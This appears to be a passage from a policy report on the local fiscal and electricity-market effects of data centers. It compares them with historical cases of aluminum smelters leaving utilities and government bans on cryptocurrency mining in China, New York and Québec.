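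In November 2026 the board paused all new applications for data centers and electrical substations. EcoPortal's *Loudoun County en Virginia frena durante un año la aprobación* (2026) and Cornfield's *Virginia's Loudoun County Pauses Data Centers Building for 12 Months* (2026) give the length of the pause as 12 months, while Yurrita's *Loudoun County leaders approve 10-month pause on data center applications* (2026) gives it as 10.

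Marketplace reports that the county has needed to keep approving data centers to maintain its revenue, because old ones lose value. The county does need new data centers for revenue to grow, but existing ones can maintain it if their owners keep replacing servers at similar cost. The pause covers only new applications, so it should cost the county little in the next few years. A collapse in demand for AI would cost much more, because it would also slow server purchases for data centers that are already open.

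### Few jobs but many beneficiaries

A typical Virginia data center has about 50 permanent workers. If it costs $1.47 billion including servers, as in the example above, it provides about 0.03 permanent jobs per million dollars invested. When Hyundai announced an electric car factory near Savannah, Georgia, in 2022, it promised 8,100 jobs for $5.5 billion, or about 1.5 per million. Hyundai's figure was a promise and the data center's cost is an assumption, but the factory would still provide many more jobs per dollar if either were off by half.

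Construction work can become nearly permanent where companies keep building. If each building takes 18 months and a county always has three under way, companies finish 20 there in a decade. With up to 1,500 workers on each building, a few thousand electricians, pipefitters and other workers may have jobs throughout, though many live and vote elsewhere. The 20 finished buildings employ about 1,000 people.

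A data center's small workforce helps the county's budget, whereas a factory brings in workers who need roads and police and whose children need schools. According to UAGetInvolved's *Data Centers Can Strengthen Local Budgets & Economies*, Loudoun receives about $26 in tax from data centers for every dollar of services it provides to them. The site, which promotes data centers and appears to belong to the pipefitters' union, leaves out effects outside the county budget, such as noise and higher electricity bills. Even so, a data center clearly pays the county far more than it costs to serve. Data centers occupy less than 3 percent of Loudoun's land, according to *Workloads, Watts, and Where They Land* (Rizer, 2025), a presentation by the county's economic development director.

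Hardly anyone in Loudoun depends on a data center for a paycheck, but nearly every household benefits from lower taxes or better-funded schools. Residents don't have the same reason to defend the industry that factory workers have, because workers know at once when a factory closes, while a homeowner may notice the loss of a data center only as a slightly higher tax bill a year or two later. People who live beside a data center also hear it every day.

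### Quincy and Abilene

Quincy, a farm town of about 8,000 people in central Washington, has attracted Microsoft and other data center owners since the 2000s with cheap power from dams on the Columbia River. Washington limits how much most local governments can raise their yearly property tax collections, but tax on new construction doesn't count toward the limit. New data centers therefore bring in some extra money and also lower the tax rate for everyone else. The benefit is larger for school construction bonds, because voters approve a fixed sum and property owners split it in proportion to taxable value. Data centers can pay for most of a new school while their employees' families add few students to it.

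This system also passes losses directly to residents. Suppose data centers hold three quarters of a school district's taxable value and bond payments are $10 million a year, so everyone else pays $2.5 million. If the data centers lose half their value because their owners stop buying servers, everyone else's share rises from 25 to 40 percent, or $4 million. Elected officials in Loudoun would have to choose between raising taxes and cutting services, while in Quincy bills for the bonds would rise automatically.

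Abilene, a city in west Texas, hosts the first campus of Stargate, the data center venture of OpenAI and its partners. The city and its county attracted the project by agreeing to forgive most of their property tax on it for a period of years. If Loudoun granted an 85 percent abatement on the $1 billion of servers, it would collect about $10 million in tax over the first five years instead of $66 million. A ten-year abatement could cover two full generations of servers, so the county would never collect full tax on either while it was new.

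A city that granted its data center a large tax abatement has less revenue to lose if the data center closes early. Its officials may still defend the project, because they have promised voters that it will benefit the city and most of the tax revenue would come after the abatement ends. But they would be defending expected revenue, whereas Loudoun already uses its data center taxes to pay teachers.

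### Who speaks for and against the industry

County development officials promote data centers as good for household finances. Rizer, Loudoun's development director, told Tucker (2026), in *Data Center Tax Break Under Fire*, that people used to understand that data centers "were the reason we were building schools and keeping taxes low." The school system has more money at stake than any other public body in the county. Landowners benefit because data center developers can pay more for a site than most other buyers. By Rizer's figures, a data center's assessed value per square foot is three times that of the next most valuable use.

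The Loudoun Chamber of Commerce, which represents the wider business community, gave members arguments to use against stricter zoning at board meetings. These included that data centers produce "the most net tax dollars for the County" and that the proposal had already hurt Loudoun's reputation with other industries (Loudoun Chamber of Commerce's *Talking Points*). The Chamber's president, Tony Howard, also criticized Virginia's new electricity tax on data centers (Howard, in *Virginia Should Not Balance Its Budget on One Industry*). The warning in Howard's title could also apply to Loudoun, which relies on the industry far more than the state does. The Data Center Coalition objected that the pause could lead to lost jobs, lost investment and lawsuits.

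Most of the opposition comes from residents, who complain about noise, diesel exhaust from backup generators, and the use of water and power. They have won some support from officials who benefit from the taxes. Juli Briskman, the supervisor who proposed the pause, told States Newsroom that data center money had let the county fully fund its schools and build a $16 million crisis center in two years, but also that the county had "become fiscally over reliant on data centers." In its *Statement of Support for Eliminating Tax Exemptions for Data Center Equipment*, the county's Democratic committee supports ending the state's sales tax exemption, even though that could reduce the purchases Loudoun taxes.

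Residents and elected officials fought Amazon's plan for data centers on a former university campus in Ashburn, and Amazon dropped it in October 2026 (Alnwick 2026, *Amazon drops plans for data centers on former George Washington University campus*). Prince William County is instead charging the industry more. Its board raised the tax rate on computers from $4.15 to $4.50 and cut the rate on real estate, according to Occoquan District's *Prince William County Fiscal Year 2027 Budget*. The change may reduce residents' complaints, but it makes the county more dependent on companies buying servers.

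Debbie Neuhaus-Palmer, a retired science teacher in Loudoun, told Marketplace she would pay up to $1,500 more a year in property tax if that would stop the data centers. An increase of that size might well be enough to replace the growth in tax revenue the county would lose by approving no more of them. Replacing all the revenue from existing data centers would cost a family of three almost $9,000 a year.

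## What happened when utilities lost aluminum smelters

No American utility has yet lost most of its data center load, but several have lost the aluminum smelters that dominated their sales. A smelter makes aluminum by running a strong electric current through dissolved aluminum oxide, day and night. One plant can use as much power as a city of 100,000 people, according to the Northwest Power and Conservation Council, a regional planning agency.

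### Two smelters leave a Kentucky cooperative

Big Rivers Electric Corporation generates power for three rural cooperatives in western Kentucky, which had about 112,000 customers in 2013. The customers own the cooperatives, which own Big Rivers, so it has no outside shareholders. Two smelters, at Hawesville and Sebree, used 850 of the roughly 1,500 megawatts on its system, according to the Kentucky Public Service Commission's *Application of Big Rivers Electric Corporation for a General Adjustment in Rates* (2014). At full production they accounted for about three quarters of the electricity Big Rivers sold in its territory and two thirds of its revenue.

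The Kentucky Public Service Commission's *Application of Big Rivers Electric Corporation for an Adjustment of Rates* (2013) recounts that the smelters had already changed suppliers once. In 1998 Big Rivers leased out its power plants for 25 years, and the smelters agreed to buy a growing share of their power at market prices. By 2007 those prices had risen so much that the smelters said they could not stay in business. Big Rivers ended the lease and took back its plants in 2009 to supply the smelters at cost. The new contracts let either smelter leave on one year's notice.

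Cheap shale gas then pushed market prices below Big Rivers' costs. Century Aluminum gave notice for Hawesville in August 2012. Rio Tinto Alcan gave notice for Sebree in January 2013 and sold that smelter to Century a few months later. The commission let both smelters buy power on the open market, and they stayed open, keeping about 700 workers at Hawesville and 500 at Sebree, the Associated Press (2014) reported. Big Rivers, meanwhile, was planning to cut its workforce from 611 to 431 because it expected to shut down two coal plants.

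### How the commission divided the loss

| | Hawesville | Sebree |
|---|---|---|
| Load lost | 482 megawatts | About 370 to 400 megawatts |
| Yearly revenue lost | $205 million | $155 million |
| Rate increase requested | $74.5 million a year | $70.4 million a year |
| Rate increase approved | $54.2 million a year | $36.2 million a year |
| Increase in rural customers' wholesale rates | 21.9% | 16.3% |
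| Increase in the average monthly bill | $17 | $15 |

The $205 million is Big Rivers' own figure, from *Power Company, Smelter Reach Tentative Deal*. The monthly amounts come from WKYU-FM's *Big Rivers Electric Rate Increases Approved* (2013) and an April report by the Associated Press (2014).

Sebree was supposed to pay $18.3 million of the first increase but left three months later. Without Sebree's share, the two increases cost the remaining customers about $72 million a year, a fifth of the revenue Big Rivers had lost. Much of the rest had paid for fuel that Big Rivers no longer had to buy. Rural customers' wholesale rates still rose about 42 percent in all.

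Kentucky's attorney general argued that the remaining customers should pay nothing for plants they did not need. A group of industrial customers wanted Big Rivers' lenders to absorb more than two thirds of the cost of the surplus capacity. Big Rivers replied that lenders would refuse and that it might have to file for bankruptcy. The commission rejected both proposals. It pointed out that a cooperative has no investors who chose to take the risk, and found that Big Rivers had not acted imprudently, since it had surplus plants only because it had rescued the smelters.

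The commission softened the increases in two ways. It let Big Rivers use reserve funds to hold down bills for a while. The 2009 agreement had created a fund of $157 million, and the commission had insisted on adding another of $60.9 million. It also kept depreciation of the Coleman and Wilson coal plants out of rates, but Big Rivers could record these costs and ask to collect them later.

By the end of 2019, Big Rivers had set aside or was asking to set aside about $372 million in costs, according to the Kentucky Public Service Commission's *Electronic Application of Big Rivers Electric Corporation for Approval* (2020). That was more than $3,000 for each of the 118,000 customers its members then served. Big Rivers began paying down the balance in 2021, partly with earnings it could otherwise have returned to customers.

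Big Rivers still had $181.4 million to recover at the end of 2025, according to the Kentucky Public Service Commission's *Electronic Application of Big Rivers Electric Corporation for Annual Review* (2026). This total may include $81.5 million for another plant, Green Station. Big Rivers expects to recover the full balance in about ten years, more than two decades after the smelters left. The balance fell by only $6.5 million in 2025, so meeting that forecast would require much faster recovery.

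### Finding new buyers

Big Rivers had planned to idle Wilson but found enough buyers to keep it running. In 2016 the commission approved a plan to sell power to as many as nine Kentucky cities, according to WEKU's *PSC Approves Big Rivers Plan to Sell Power to Nine Ky Cities* (2016). Big Rivers also signed contracts with the city of Owensboro and buyers in Nebraska. Coleman, which had higher costs, stopped running in 2014 and never reopened. Big Rivers finished demolishing it in December 2025.

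Big Rivers' credit rating took about as long to recover as its sales. Three rating agencies cut it below investment grade in 2013, which made borrowing more expensive. One agency restored its investment-grade rating in 2018, and by October 2022 all three rated the utility one step above the lowest investment grade.

In 2023 the steelmaker Nucor opened a large mill in Big Rivers' territory, which strengthened the utility's finances. But the Kentucky Public Service Commission (2026) found that Big Rivers had included the cost of serving the mill in a fuel surcharge on other customers, possibly making the surcharge too high, and ordered it to propose an adjustment. According to Forward Kentucky's *Kentuckians paid millions in electricity costs for a steel mill*, other customers covered millions of dollars of the mill's costs. Big Rivers argued that sales to Nucor had also raised the credits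 on customers' bills. A new customer can use a utility's spare capacity and still leave other customers paying part of the cost of serving it, depending on how the utility sets its rates.

### A data center on the Hawesville site

The Hawesville smelter stayed open for a time by buying electricity at market prices, but it closed in 2022, when those prices soared, and more than 600 people lost their jobs. Big Rivers kept the transmission equipment in working order but lost about $10 million a year in fees for its use.

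TeraWulf, a data center developer that started in bitcoin mining, has since bought the site and is building a 482-megawatt data center there, the same size as the load that left in 2013. Anthropic has leased it for 20 years. TeraWulf (2026) expects to spend $3.5 billion to $4 billion on the buildings and expects Anthropic to spend about $10 billion on the computers.

The Kentucky commission approved the power contract on August 21, 2026. It also required Big Rivers to get the commission's approval before carrying out any amendment, according to the Kentucky Public Service Commission's *Electronic Tariff Filing of Big Rivers Electric Corporation* (2026). The Louisiana commission, by contrast, never approved Entergy's contract with Meta's subsidiary.

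The main terms appear in Big Rivers Electric Corporation's *Justified DataPower LLC/TeraWulf Inc. Retail Electric Service Agreement* (2026), and they differ greatly from the smelter's:

| | Century's smelter | TeraWulf's data center |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment | One year's notice | 15 years, with payment for the full 482 megawatts in the first 6 |
| Source of power | Big Rivers' own plants | The regional market, at the customer's cost |
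| What Big Rivers loses if the customer leaves | $205 million a year that helped pay for its plants | About $25 million a year in fees |
| Permanent jobs | About 700 | About 95 at TeraWulf, plus Anthropic's own staff |

TeraWulf must post collateral worth twice its highest expected monthly bill, plus enough to cover a year's capacity purchases. Based on its tax estimates, its electricity should cost about $230 million a year, so two months' bills would be around $40 million or somewhat more. Under Dominion's tariff in Virginia, a data center of this size would post $723 million before any discount for good credit. Big Rivers can accept much less because it is not building or reserving any power plants for TeraWulf.

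This arrangement protects Big Rivers better than it protects the wider region. The data center will add 482 megawatts of demand to the regional market without adding any supply, which could raise prices for all buyers there. An environmental lawyer also warned that other customers might bear regional transmission costs (Niemeyer, 2026, *State utility regulator approves contract for hyperscale data center in Hancock County*).

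Big Rivers' customers will benefit if the data center runs as planned. Sixty percent of any earnings above the level the commission allows goes toward the costs left by the smelters, and the rest goes toward bill credits. If all $25 million in fees counted as extra earnings, $15 million a year would go toward those costs. Households are still paying the smelter costs and would then depend partly on an AI company to pay them off.

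TeraWulf estimates that local governments and schools could gain more than $22 million in the data center's first full year of operation. Gary Elder, who worked at the smelter for 40 years, told Niemeyer that the project "might not be a bad thing" because of the taxes, but he worried about noise, pollution and utility bills.

Other former smelter sites have attracted computing companies because the power lines are already there. Bitcoin miners moved to the site of Alcoa's closed smelter in Rockdale, Texas, and Google has planned data centers on former smelter land in The Dalles, Oregon.

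### Bonneville pays smelters to stop

The Bonneville Power Administration, a federal agency, sells electricity from dams on the Columbia River and its tributaries. The government began building the dams in the 1930s, and at first they produced far more power than the Pacific Northwest could use. Bonneville sold the surplus cheaply to smelters and a few other factories, which bought directly from the agency instead of from a local utility. The Northwest Power and Conservation Council counts 15 of these customers at the peak, including 11 aluminum plants. They used an average of 2,500 megawatts, enough for more than 2 million homes, according to Bonneville's *Learn the intertwined history of BPA and direct service industries* (2024).

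In the 1990s, market prices for electricity were low, and Bonneville worried that the smelters would leave it with power it could not sell. To keep them, it gave some of them the right to resell their electricity, according to minutes of the Aluminum Industry Study Group (2001). That right became very valuable during the West Coast energy crisis of 2000 and 2001, when wholesale prices rose at least tenfold.

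The Columbia Falls Aluminum Company in Montana stopped making metal and sold its power instead. It had 585 workers and gave those it laid off a full year's wages and benefits, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Aluminum makers' business plan*. Critics asked why a company should keep the profit from reselling publicly subsidized power.

Bonneville also bought power back directly, because replacing it on the market would have cost far more. In May 2001 it made a deal with Columbia Falls that freed 167 megawatts and kept the workers on full pay (*BPA buys back power from another aluminum company*, Oil & Gas Journal, 2001). In June it agreed to pay Golden Northwest $20 per megawatt-hour to keep its smelters closed (*Smelter Owner Agrees to Stay Offline*, 2001). At that price, selling back 167 megawatts for a year would bring in about $29 million, or $50,000 for each worker at Columbia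 Falls. Bonneville could therefore compensate both the owners and the workers.

By that summer, all ten smelters in the region had shut down or nearly shut down. Many never restarted, because power still cost more than before the crisis, aluminum prices were weak, and the plants were old. Marsh found in *Northwest in excess* that the region went from an electricity shortage to a surplus that was hard to sell.

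The surviving smelters asked for further help, and opposition grew. Local public utilities had the first legal claim on Bonneville's power, and their demand had grown enough to use all of it. Many of Bonneville's other customers argued against giving the smelters more power or subsidies, according to Electricity Forum's *Intalco will struggle with new power deal*. Bonneville then proposed paying smelters the cash value of a power contract instead of delivering electricity, so that it would know its costs in advance and not lose money if a smelter defaulted. Opponents challenged its later contracts with Alcoa and others in court at least three times, as the Bonneville Power Administration (2016) acknowledged. By 2024, only one of the original direct industrial customers remained.

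The larger smelters each employed about a thousand people, and those jobs helped smelters get generous terms for decades. But they first got cheap power because nobody else wanted it, and they lost most of their support once other customers wanted the power.

### Threats to close in New Zealand and Ohio

The Tiwai Point smelter, near the southern tip of New Zealand, is the country's largest electricity user. It buys most of its power from Meridian, a generating company majority-owned by the government. In 2013 the government was about to sell shares in Meridian when Rio Tinto, the smelter's main owner, demanded cheaper power. Meridian lowered its price, and the government paid NZ$30 million to keep the smelter open. The timing helped Rio Tinto, because investors would have paid less for Meridian if its largest customer had been about to leave.

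In July 2020, Rio Tinto announced that it would close the smelter the following year. Shares in Meridian and another generator, Contact Energy, fell sharply. Electricity futures prices fell too, because the closure would have left a large surplus in the south and too few lines to carry it north. Contact put off deciding whether to build a new geothermal plant. In January 2021, Meridian offered a lower price and Rio Tinto agreed to stay until the end of 2024. Futures prices and the generators' shares rose again, although clean energy funds were also buying the shares at the time. Contact approved the geothermal plant a month later.

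Generators had a strong reason to give the smelter a discount, because its demand held up the price they charged everyone else. Suppose a generator sells twice as much power to other customers as to a smelter. If the smelter's demand keeps the market price $6 per unit higher, the generator can cut the smelter's price by $10 per unit and still gain, because it earns an extra $12 from other customers for each unit the smelter buys. New Zealand's Electricity Authority investigated whether such deals were costing other customers too much, and in 2022 adopted rules to restrict them.

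The smelter signed new twenty-year contracts in 2024 and agreed to use less electricity in dry years, when the hydroelectric reservoirs are low. The deal gave the generators some flexibility as well as a customer.

Ormet's smelter in Hannibal, Ohio, employed about a thousand people and bought power from AEP Ohio. In 2009, Ohio regulators approved a contract that lowered Ormet's power price when aluminum was cheap. AEP Ohio's other customers paid for the discount through a surcharge of tens of millions of dollars a year, or tens of thousands for each job. Ormet filed for bankruptcy in early 2013 and asked for more help. That October, regulators weighed the cost to other customers and granted only part of the request. Ormet shut down within days. A gas-fired power plant now stands on the site.

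### How data centers differ from smelters

Electricity is one of a smelter's largest costs, often about a third of the total, so a change in electricity prices can determine whether it stays open. At Hawesville, Anthropic's computers would cost about $2 billion a year if it replaced them every five years. TeraWulf's buildings would add about $190 million a year over the 20-year lease, and electricity about $230 million. Electricity would make up only about a tenth of the yearly cost. Even if electricity prices doubled, Anthropic would probably keep the data center running as long as it had enough work for the computers.

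For the same reason, paying a data center to stop would cost far more. At Bonneville's rate of $20 per megawatt-hour, the payment for 482 megawatts would be $84 million a year. Even adjusted for inflation since 2001, that would cover only a small part of the cost of the idle computers.

A smelter's owner could threaten to close a plant that supported a whole town. Data center owners have less power to win concessions by threatening layoffs, because data centers employ few people once construction ends. A developer has the most bargaining power before it chooses a site, when states and utilities are competing for the investment. After the data center opens, county officials may worry more about losing tax revenue than jobs.

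Utilities now protect themselves better than Big Rivers did in 2009. Contracts like Dominion's, which last fourteen years and set minimum bills, would have prevented the two smelters from leaving on a year's notice. But Big Rivers had less new money at risk, because it had already depreciated about half the original cost of its plants and equipment when the smelters left. A utility that builds gas plants for a data center starts with the whole cost still to recover.

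Finding new buyers could also be harder than it was for Big Rivers. When the smelters left, cities and a steel company still needed electricity, but a slump in AI would leave many utilities looking for new customers at once.

If regulators approve the seven additional plants, Entergy Louisiana will have about 7,500 megawatts of capacity built mainly for Meta, nearly nine times the load that Big Rivers lost. If Meta left, Entergy would have to fill that capacity, but it is a much larger company than Big Rivers and could spread the cost over many more customers.

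## What happened when governments banned cryptocurrency mining

Smelters mostly closed because of electricity and metal prices, while cryptocurrency mining is the closest case of governments ordering energy-intensive computing to stop. Miners of Bitcoin and similar currencies run computers that race to solve a puzzle by trial and error. The winner adds the next batch of transactions to the currency's records and receives new coins. This method, called proof of work, uses so much electricity that miners look for the cheapest power.

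### China's ban in 2021

China had more than half of the world's Bitcoin mining before the ban, according to *The Challenge of Regulating Dirty New Industries* (George, Han and Salvo, 2026). Nearly 90 percent of China's mining was in four regions: Xinjiang and Inner Mongolia, which burn mostly coal, and Sichuan and Yunnan, which have large dams. Many miners moved with the seasons, so Sichuan and Yunnan had 63 percent of the country's mining in the rainy summer and 30 percent in the dry winter.

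The dams often produced more power than the southwest could use, so miners were welcome customers. Feng and Borak reported that Sichuan's miners went from "model energy consumers" to pariahs within a year. The national government set off the change, and the provinces followed within weeks:

| Date in 2021 | Government | Action |
|---|---|---|
| February | Inner Mongolia | Proposed a ban on new mines but let existing ones continue |
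| May 21 | Committee of the State Council, China's cabinet | Promised a crackdown on Bitcoin mining and trading |
| May 25 | Inner Mongolia | Announced eight measures to punish mining |
| June 9 | Xinjiang | Ordered mines at industrial plants to shut down |
| June 12 | Yunnan | Said it would cut off miners' power |
| June 18 | Sichuan | Ordered power companies to stop supplying mines |

Yunnan's position was less clear than the others'. News sites reported a complete ban there, then retracted the story because the notice behind it appeared to be fake. *Another Chinese province bans Bitcoin mining* (Barrett, 2021) reports that the province had told officials to "clean up" mining.

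Many in the industry expected Sichuan to be lenient because its mines ran on hydropower, as Caixin Global's *Sichuan to Shutter Crypto Mining in Sweeping Crackdown* (2021) reported. Sichuan instead listed 26 suspected mining projects and gave power companies two days to close them. Chinese media reported that electricity to every mine in the province stopped at midnight on June 20, according to Hong Kong Free Press' *Bitcoin dives as China widens crackdown on crypto mining* (2021).

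The power companies enforced the ban against their own customers. The Sichuan branch of State Grid, the national grid company, demanded the closures, according to Verdict's *When it rains it pours*. State Grid belongs to the government and could hardly have refused. Local officials had more room to delay, and those in Sichuan took four weeks to act after the State Council committee's statement.

Beijing wanted to stop financial speculation as well as save energy. The hydropower surplus that had made miners welcome in Sichuan was also shrinking. Fortune (2021) reported that demand for hydropower had surged while drought reduced the supply. Miners there were becoming less useful to the power system, much as the smelters on the Columbia River had.

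### What the ban did to power producers

George and colleagues estimated the ban's effect by comparing the four mining regions with the rest of China before and after May 2021, adjusting for weather, season and existing trends. Electricity use fell by an average of 1,170 gigawatt-hours a month, or 5 percent, in each mining region. The total reduction averaged about 6.4 gigawatts of continuous demand, almost twice what the five leading AI developers needed for frontier research at the end of 2025.

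Power plants in the four regions nevertheless generated about as much as before. Their net exports to other provinces rose by an average of 1,679 gigawatt-hours a month, or 14 percent. Exports rose by more than local use fell because two huge dams opened in Sichuan and Yunnan in June 2021. Inner Mongolia gained no new capacity and still exported more, so some of the power that miners had used must have gone to other buyers. Owners of coal plants did less well, since generation from fossil fuels fell 5.5 percent.

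China's measured share of Bitcoin mining dropped to zero in July and August 2021. That figure is doubtful because it is based on the internet addresses of miners in certain pools, which are groups that combine their computing and share the rewards. Those pools covered only 32 to 38 percent of the world's mining, and anyone still mining in China had good reason to hide. Some miners resumed illegally later that year, though at well below the old level.

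Most mining in China did stop, since the world's total fell by about as much as China's estimated share. But George and colleagues found no drop in electricity use in Sichuan. They suggest that miners there may have connected to small dams off the main grid, where regulators would not see them.

### Where the miners went

Bitcoin's software issues a fixed number of coins about every ten minutes, however many computers compete for them. If half of all mining stops, the remaining miners earn twice as many coins for the same electricity. China's ban therefore made mining more profitable everywhere else, while Chinese owners had machines they could no longer legally use in China. "We're scrambling to find overseas mines," one Sichuan insider told the Global Times, as quoted in the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *90% of China's Bitcoin mining capacity shut down*.

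Customs records show that Chinese exports of mining equipment to the main mining countries rose 30 percent relative to similar electronics, and US imports of mining machines rose 58 percent. Most of these US imports went to states that already had large mines, such as Texas and Georgia. Kazakhstan also attracted Chinese miners, but George and colleagues found little change in the other mining countries as a group.

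The United States' share of the world's cryptocurrency mining was about 8 percent in 2020 and more than 30 percent from July 2021, according to *When cryptomining comes to town* (Benetton, Compiani and Morse, 2023). Part of the increase occurred because China's share disappeared, which at least doubled every other country's share. But American miners also more than doubled their computing power.

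Electricity use in the five main US mining states rose by a combined 2,078 gigawatt-hours a month. George and colleagues conclude that relocation to the United States canceled 31 percent of the ban's effect on electricity use and 37 percent of its effect on fossil generation. They calculated these figures by pooling the two countries' data, which gives a larger drop in China than estimating each country separately. In the separate estimates, the American increase was 44 percent of the Chinese decrease. American use kept rising in the months after the ban, so the offset was still growing.

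Owners of old American coal plants were among those who benefited from the ban. In states with cryptocurrency mining, these plants ran 1.8 hours more per day afterward, an increase of 13 percent, while similar plants in other states were cutting back. A ban in one country can therefore give power companies in another new customers and a reason to defend them.

Miners can also keep their computers in place and use them for something else. In September 2022 Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency, switched to a method that needs almost no computing. Its miners had used graphics processors, which can do many kinds of work, and some immediately began mining other currencies. George and colleagues estimate that this offset about 30 percent of the computing that Ethereum no longer needed. The figure is 22 percent without Litecoin and Dogecoin, which miners produce mainly with specialized chips.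 Both figures are rough because a calculation can take much more work for one currency than for another.

The same study's estimate of the electricity saved is less credible. Even its lowest figure, 6.8 gigawatt-hours per hour in the United States, comes to about 60 terawatt-hours a year. That is about three times Ghana's electricity use, but the study puts Ethereum's worldwide energy use at roughly Ghana's level.

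### New York's two-year pause

New York was one of the five states where electricity use rose after China's ban. In June 2022 its legislature passed a moratorium on some kinds of mining, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that November.

New York's law was much narrower than China's ban. It barred the state for two years from issuing or renewing air permits for fossil-fueled power plants that directly supplied proof-of-work mines, according to Associated Press' *New York bans new crypto mining power plants* (2022). The law also required a study of mining's environmental effects. Mines that bought electricity from the grid, including those in the north that depended on hydropower, could keep operating and expand.

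Legislators worried mainly about companies that revived old power plants to run their own mining computers. The best-known example was Greenidge, a gas plant in the Finger Lakes. Its owner's chief financial officer said in 2020 that the company would "either sell the generated power or mine crypto with that power," whichever paid more. Mining gave such a plant a way to stay open when electricity prices were low.

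Environmental groups, including Earthjustice and Food & Water Watch, campaigned for the law, arguing that burning gas to mine Bitcoin would undermine the state's climate targets. Cryptocurrency companies lobbied hard against it, saying it would hurt economic development and single out one industry, according to the Associated Press' *NY gov signs novel law that limits cryptomining, for now*. The International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers (IBEW), whose members wire both power plants and data centers, also opposed it, according to New York Focus' *Electrical Workers Union Fights to Expand Fossil Fuel-Powered Crypto Mining* (2022).

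Hochul took almost six months to decide. In that time she won election, and the bankruptcy of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX made the industry a less attractive ally. The union's opposition may have contributed to the delay but did not stop the law. Mining offered electricians far less work than the data center construction under way in 2026.

New York's pause ended in November 2024 without driving mining out of the state. Greenidge kept running while it fought in court against the state's separate refusal to renew its air permit. The state's 2026 pause concerns data centers.

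### What mines did to local bills

Households in northern New York had complained about mining long before the state acted. The small city of Plattsburgh had two mines by 2017. During a cold spell that winter, the city needed more electricity than its usual cheap supply could provide and had to buy the rest at higher prices. The mines helped add nearly $10 to the average household's bill for January 2018, and in March the city council voted unanimously for an 18-month moratorium.

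Benetton and colleagues tried to measure this effect in Upstate New York (the state excluding New York City and Long Island). They used changes in the price of Bitcoin. Comparing electricity prices directly with the amount of mining would have been misleading, because cheap power attracts miners. A higher Bitcoin price makes miners want more electricity but gives ordinary households no reason to change their use. If electricity prices rise when the price of Bitcoin does, miners are the likely cause.

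They estimate that mining cost the average household an extra $88 a year and the average small business $168:

| Effect of mining in Upstate New York | Per year |
|---|---|
| Extra cost to households | $204 million |
| Extra cost to small businesses | $92 million |
| Extra local government revenue | Almost $40 million |
| Net loss to residents and small businesses | $257 million |

Local governments therefore recovered only about 14 percent of what their residents lost. The losses also spread much further than the revenue. Benetton and colleagues found mines in just 15 communities, but a higher price on the regional grid affects customers far from any mine.

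The cost estimate may be too high. Natural gas prices in the Northeast spiked in early January 2018, weeks after Bitcoin reached its peak, and gas plants often set the price of electricity there. The study adjusts for weather, but that may not remove the whole effect of the higher gas prices. Benetton and Compiani also had funding from a research program of Ripple, a company whose currency does not use mining.

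The study estimates that power producers' revenue rose by at most $415 million a year and their profit by at least $62 million, assuming a 15 percent margin. The actual increase in profit was probably well above that minimum, because existing plants keep nearly all of a price increase, as they have in PJM.

In China the government fixed electricity prices, so mines could not raise them, but they could leave less power for other users. Benetton and colleagues found that after mines arrived in an inland city, investment fell by 19 percent and wages by 10 percent compared with similar cities. Those effects seem large for a few warehouses of computers, and cities with mines may have differed from the others in other ways. But if mines did crowd out factories, local officials had less to lose from the ban than the miners' electricity payments suggest.

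A mine's neighbors can also lose money when it closes. Residents of Stokmarknes, in Norway's Hadsel municipality, had complained for years about the cooling fans of a Bitcoin mine run by Kryptovault. When it shut down in 2024, the mayor, Kjell-Børge Freiberg, told the broadcaster NRK, "We are very, very happy." But according to The Block, the mine had provided about 20 percent of the revenue of the local grid company, Noranett.

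Noranett's lines and substations cost nearly as much without the mine, so the remaining customers had to pay more. DL News reported a 20 percent increase in electric bills, but the increase was almost certainly in the grid charge alone, which in Norway is separate from the price of electricity. CryptoRank's *Closure of BTC Mine in Norway Leads to 20% High Electricity Bill* describes it as a rise in the payment to the grid company. The size of the increase is also consistent with this, since a company that loses 20 percent of its revenue must charge its other customers 25 percent more to replace it all, or somewhat less if its costs also fall.

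The results from Hadsel and upstate New York are consistent. A large customer makes generation more expensive where power is scarce, but it also helps pay for the power lines. Whether its neighbors gain or lose when it leaves depends on which effect is larger.

### A utility that wanted fewer miners

Hydro-Québec, the electric utility owned by the province of Québec, had surplus power from its dams and sought out cryptocurrency miners to buy it, then spent eight years trying to limit them. In one week in January 2018, the number of possible mining projects more than doubled to 70 (Lampert, *Canada's Hydro Quebec unable to meet demand from digital currency miners*, 2018). By June the utility had stopped processing miners' requests. The provincial regulator let it charge new miners 15 Canadian cents per kilowatt-hour, about three times the earlier price (Bloomberg News, *Quebec hikes power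 prices to slow crypto miners*, 2018).

Hydro-Québec then proposed to ration the power. Miners would bid above the standard rate for a fixed block, and the utility would also rank them by jobs, payroll and investment per megawatt (Hydro-Québec, *The blockchain industry in Québec*, 2018). They would have to reduce their use on request for up to 300 hours a year, mainly on the coldest winter days.

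Québec's energy regulator approved 300 megawatts for cryptocurrency mining in 2019, on top of 368 megawatts for existing miners, according to Hydro-Québec's *The Régie de l'énergie hands down its decision in the blockchain file* (2019). By November 2022 about 270 megawatts were still available, and Hydro-Québec asked to stop offering them. It expected Québec's annual demand to grow by 25 terawatt-hours, or 14 percent, by 2032 as people switched to electric cars and heating (Hydro-Québec's *Growth in electricity demand expected to continue in Québec* (2022)). The remaining 270 megawatts would have added more than 2 terawatt-hours a year if used around the clock. The regulator suspended the offer in January 2023.

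An American utility whose shareholders earn a return on new plants would probably have welcomed the miners' demand. Hydro-Québec's advantage is cheap power from dams it built long ago, and new supply is likely to cost more. Once its surplus was gone, selling power to miners left less to sell to factories or export to the United States unless it built new capacity.

In February 2026 Hydro-Québec proposed new rates averaging 19.5 cents for cryptocurrency miners and 13 cents for large data centers (Hydro-Québec's *A new rate for data centres and a rate adjustment for blockchains* (2026)). It justified the higher rate by citing mining's "limited economic benefits." Although the data center rate is about double what other large customers pay, the utility expects data centers to grow from about 200 megawatts to 1,000 by 2035. It expects no growth in mining.

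Miners have responded partly by changing businesses. Bitfarms is moving its 170 megawatts in Québec from mining to AI, according to The Logic. At full use year-round, paying the data center rate instead of the mining rate would save it about C$97 million a year. Hydro-Québec's effort to discourage mining could therefore leave the same company using the same power for AI.

Bitfarms and another miner, Hive, also sued over government decrees that supported the new rates. In October 2026 a judge struck down the decrees, ruling that the government may express concerns to the regulator but may not dictate the result. Hydro-Québec is still asking for the increases, according to The Canadian Press' *Hydro-Québec to boost rates for data centres despite court ruling* (2026).

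### Whether AI could move the same way

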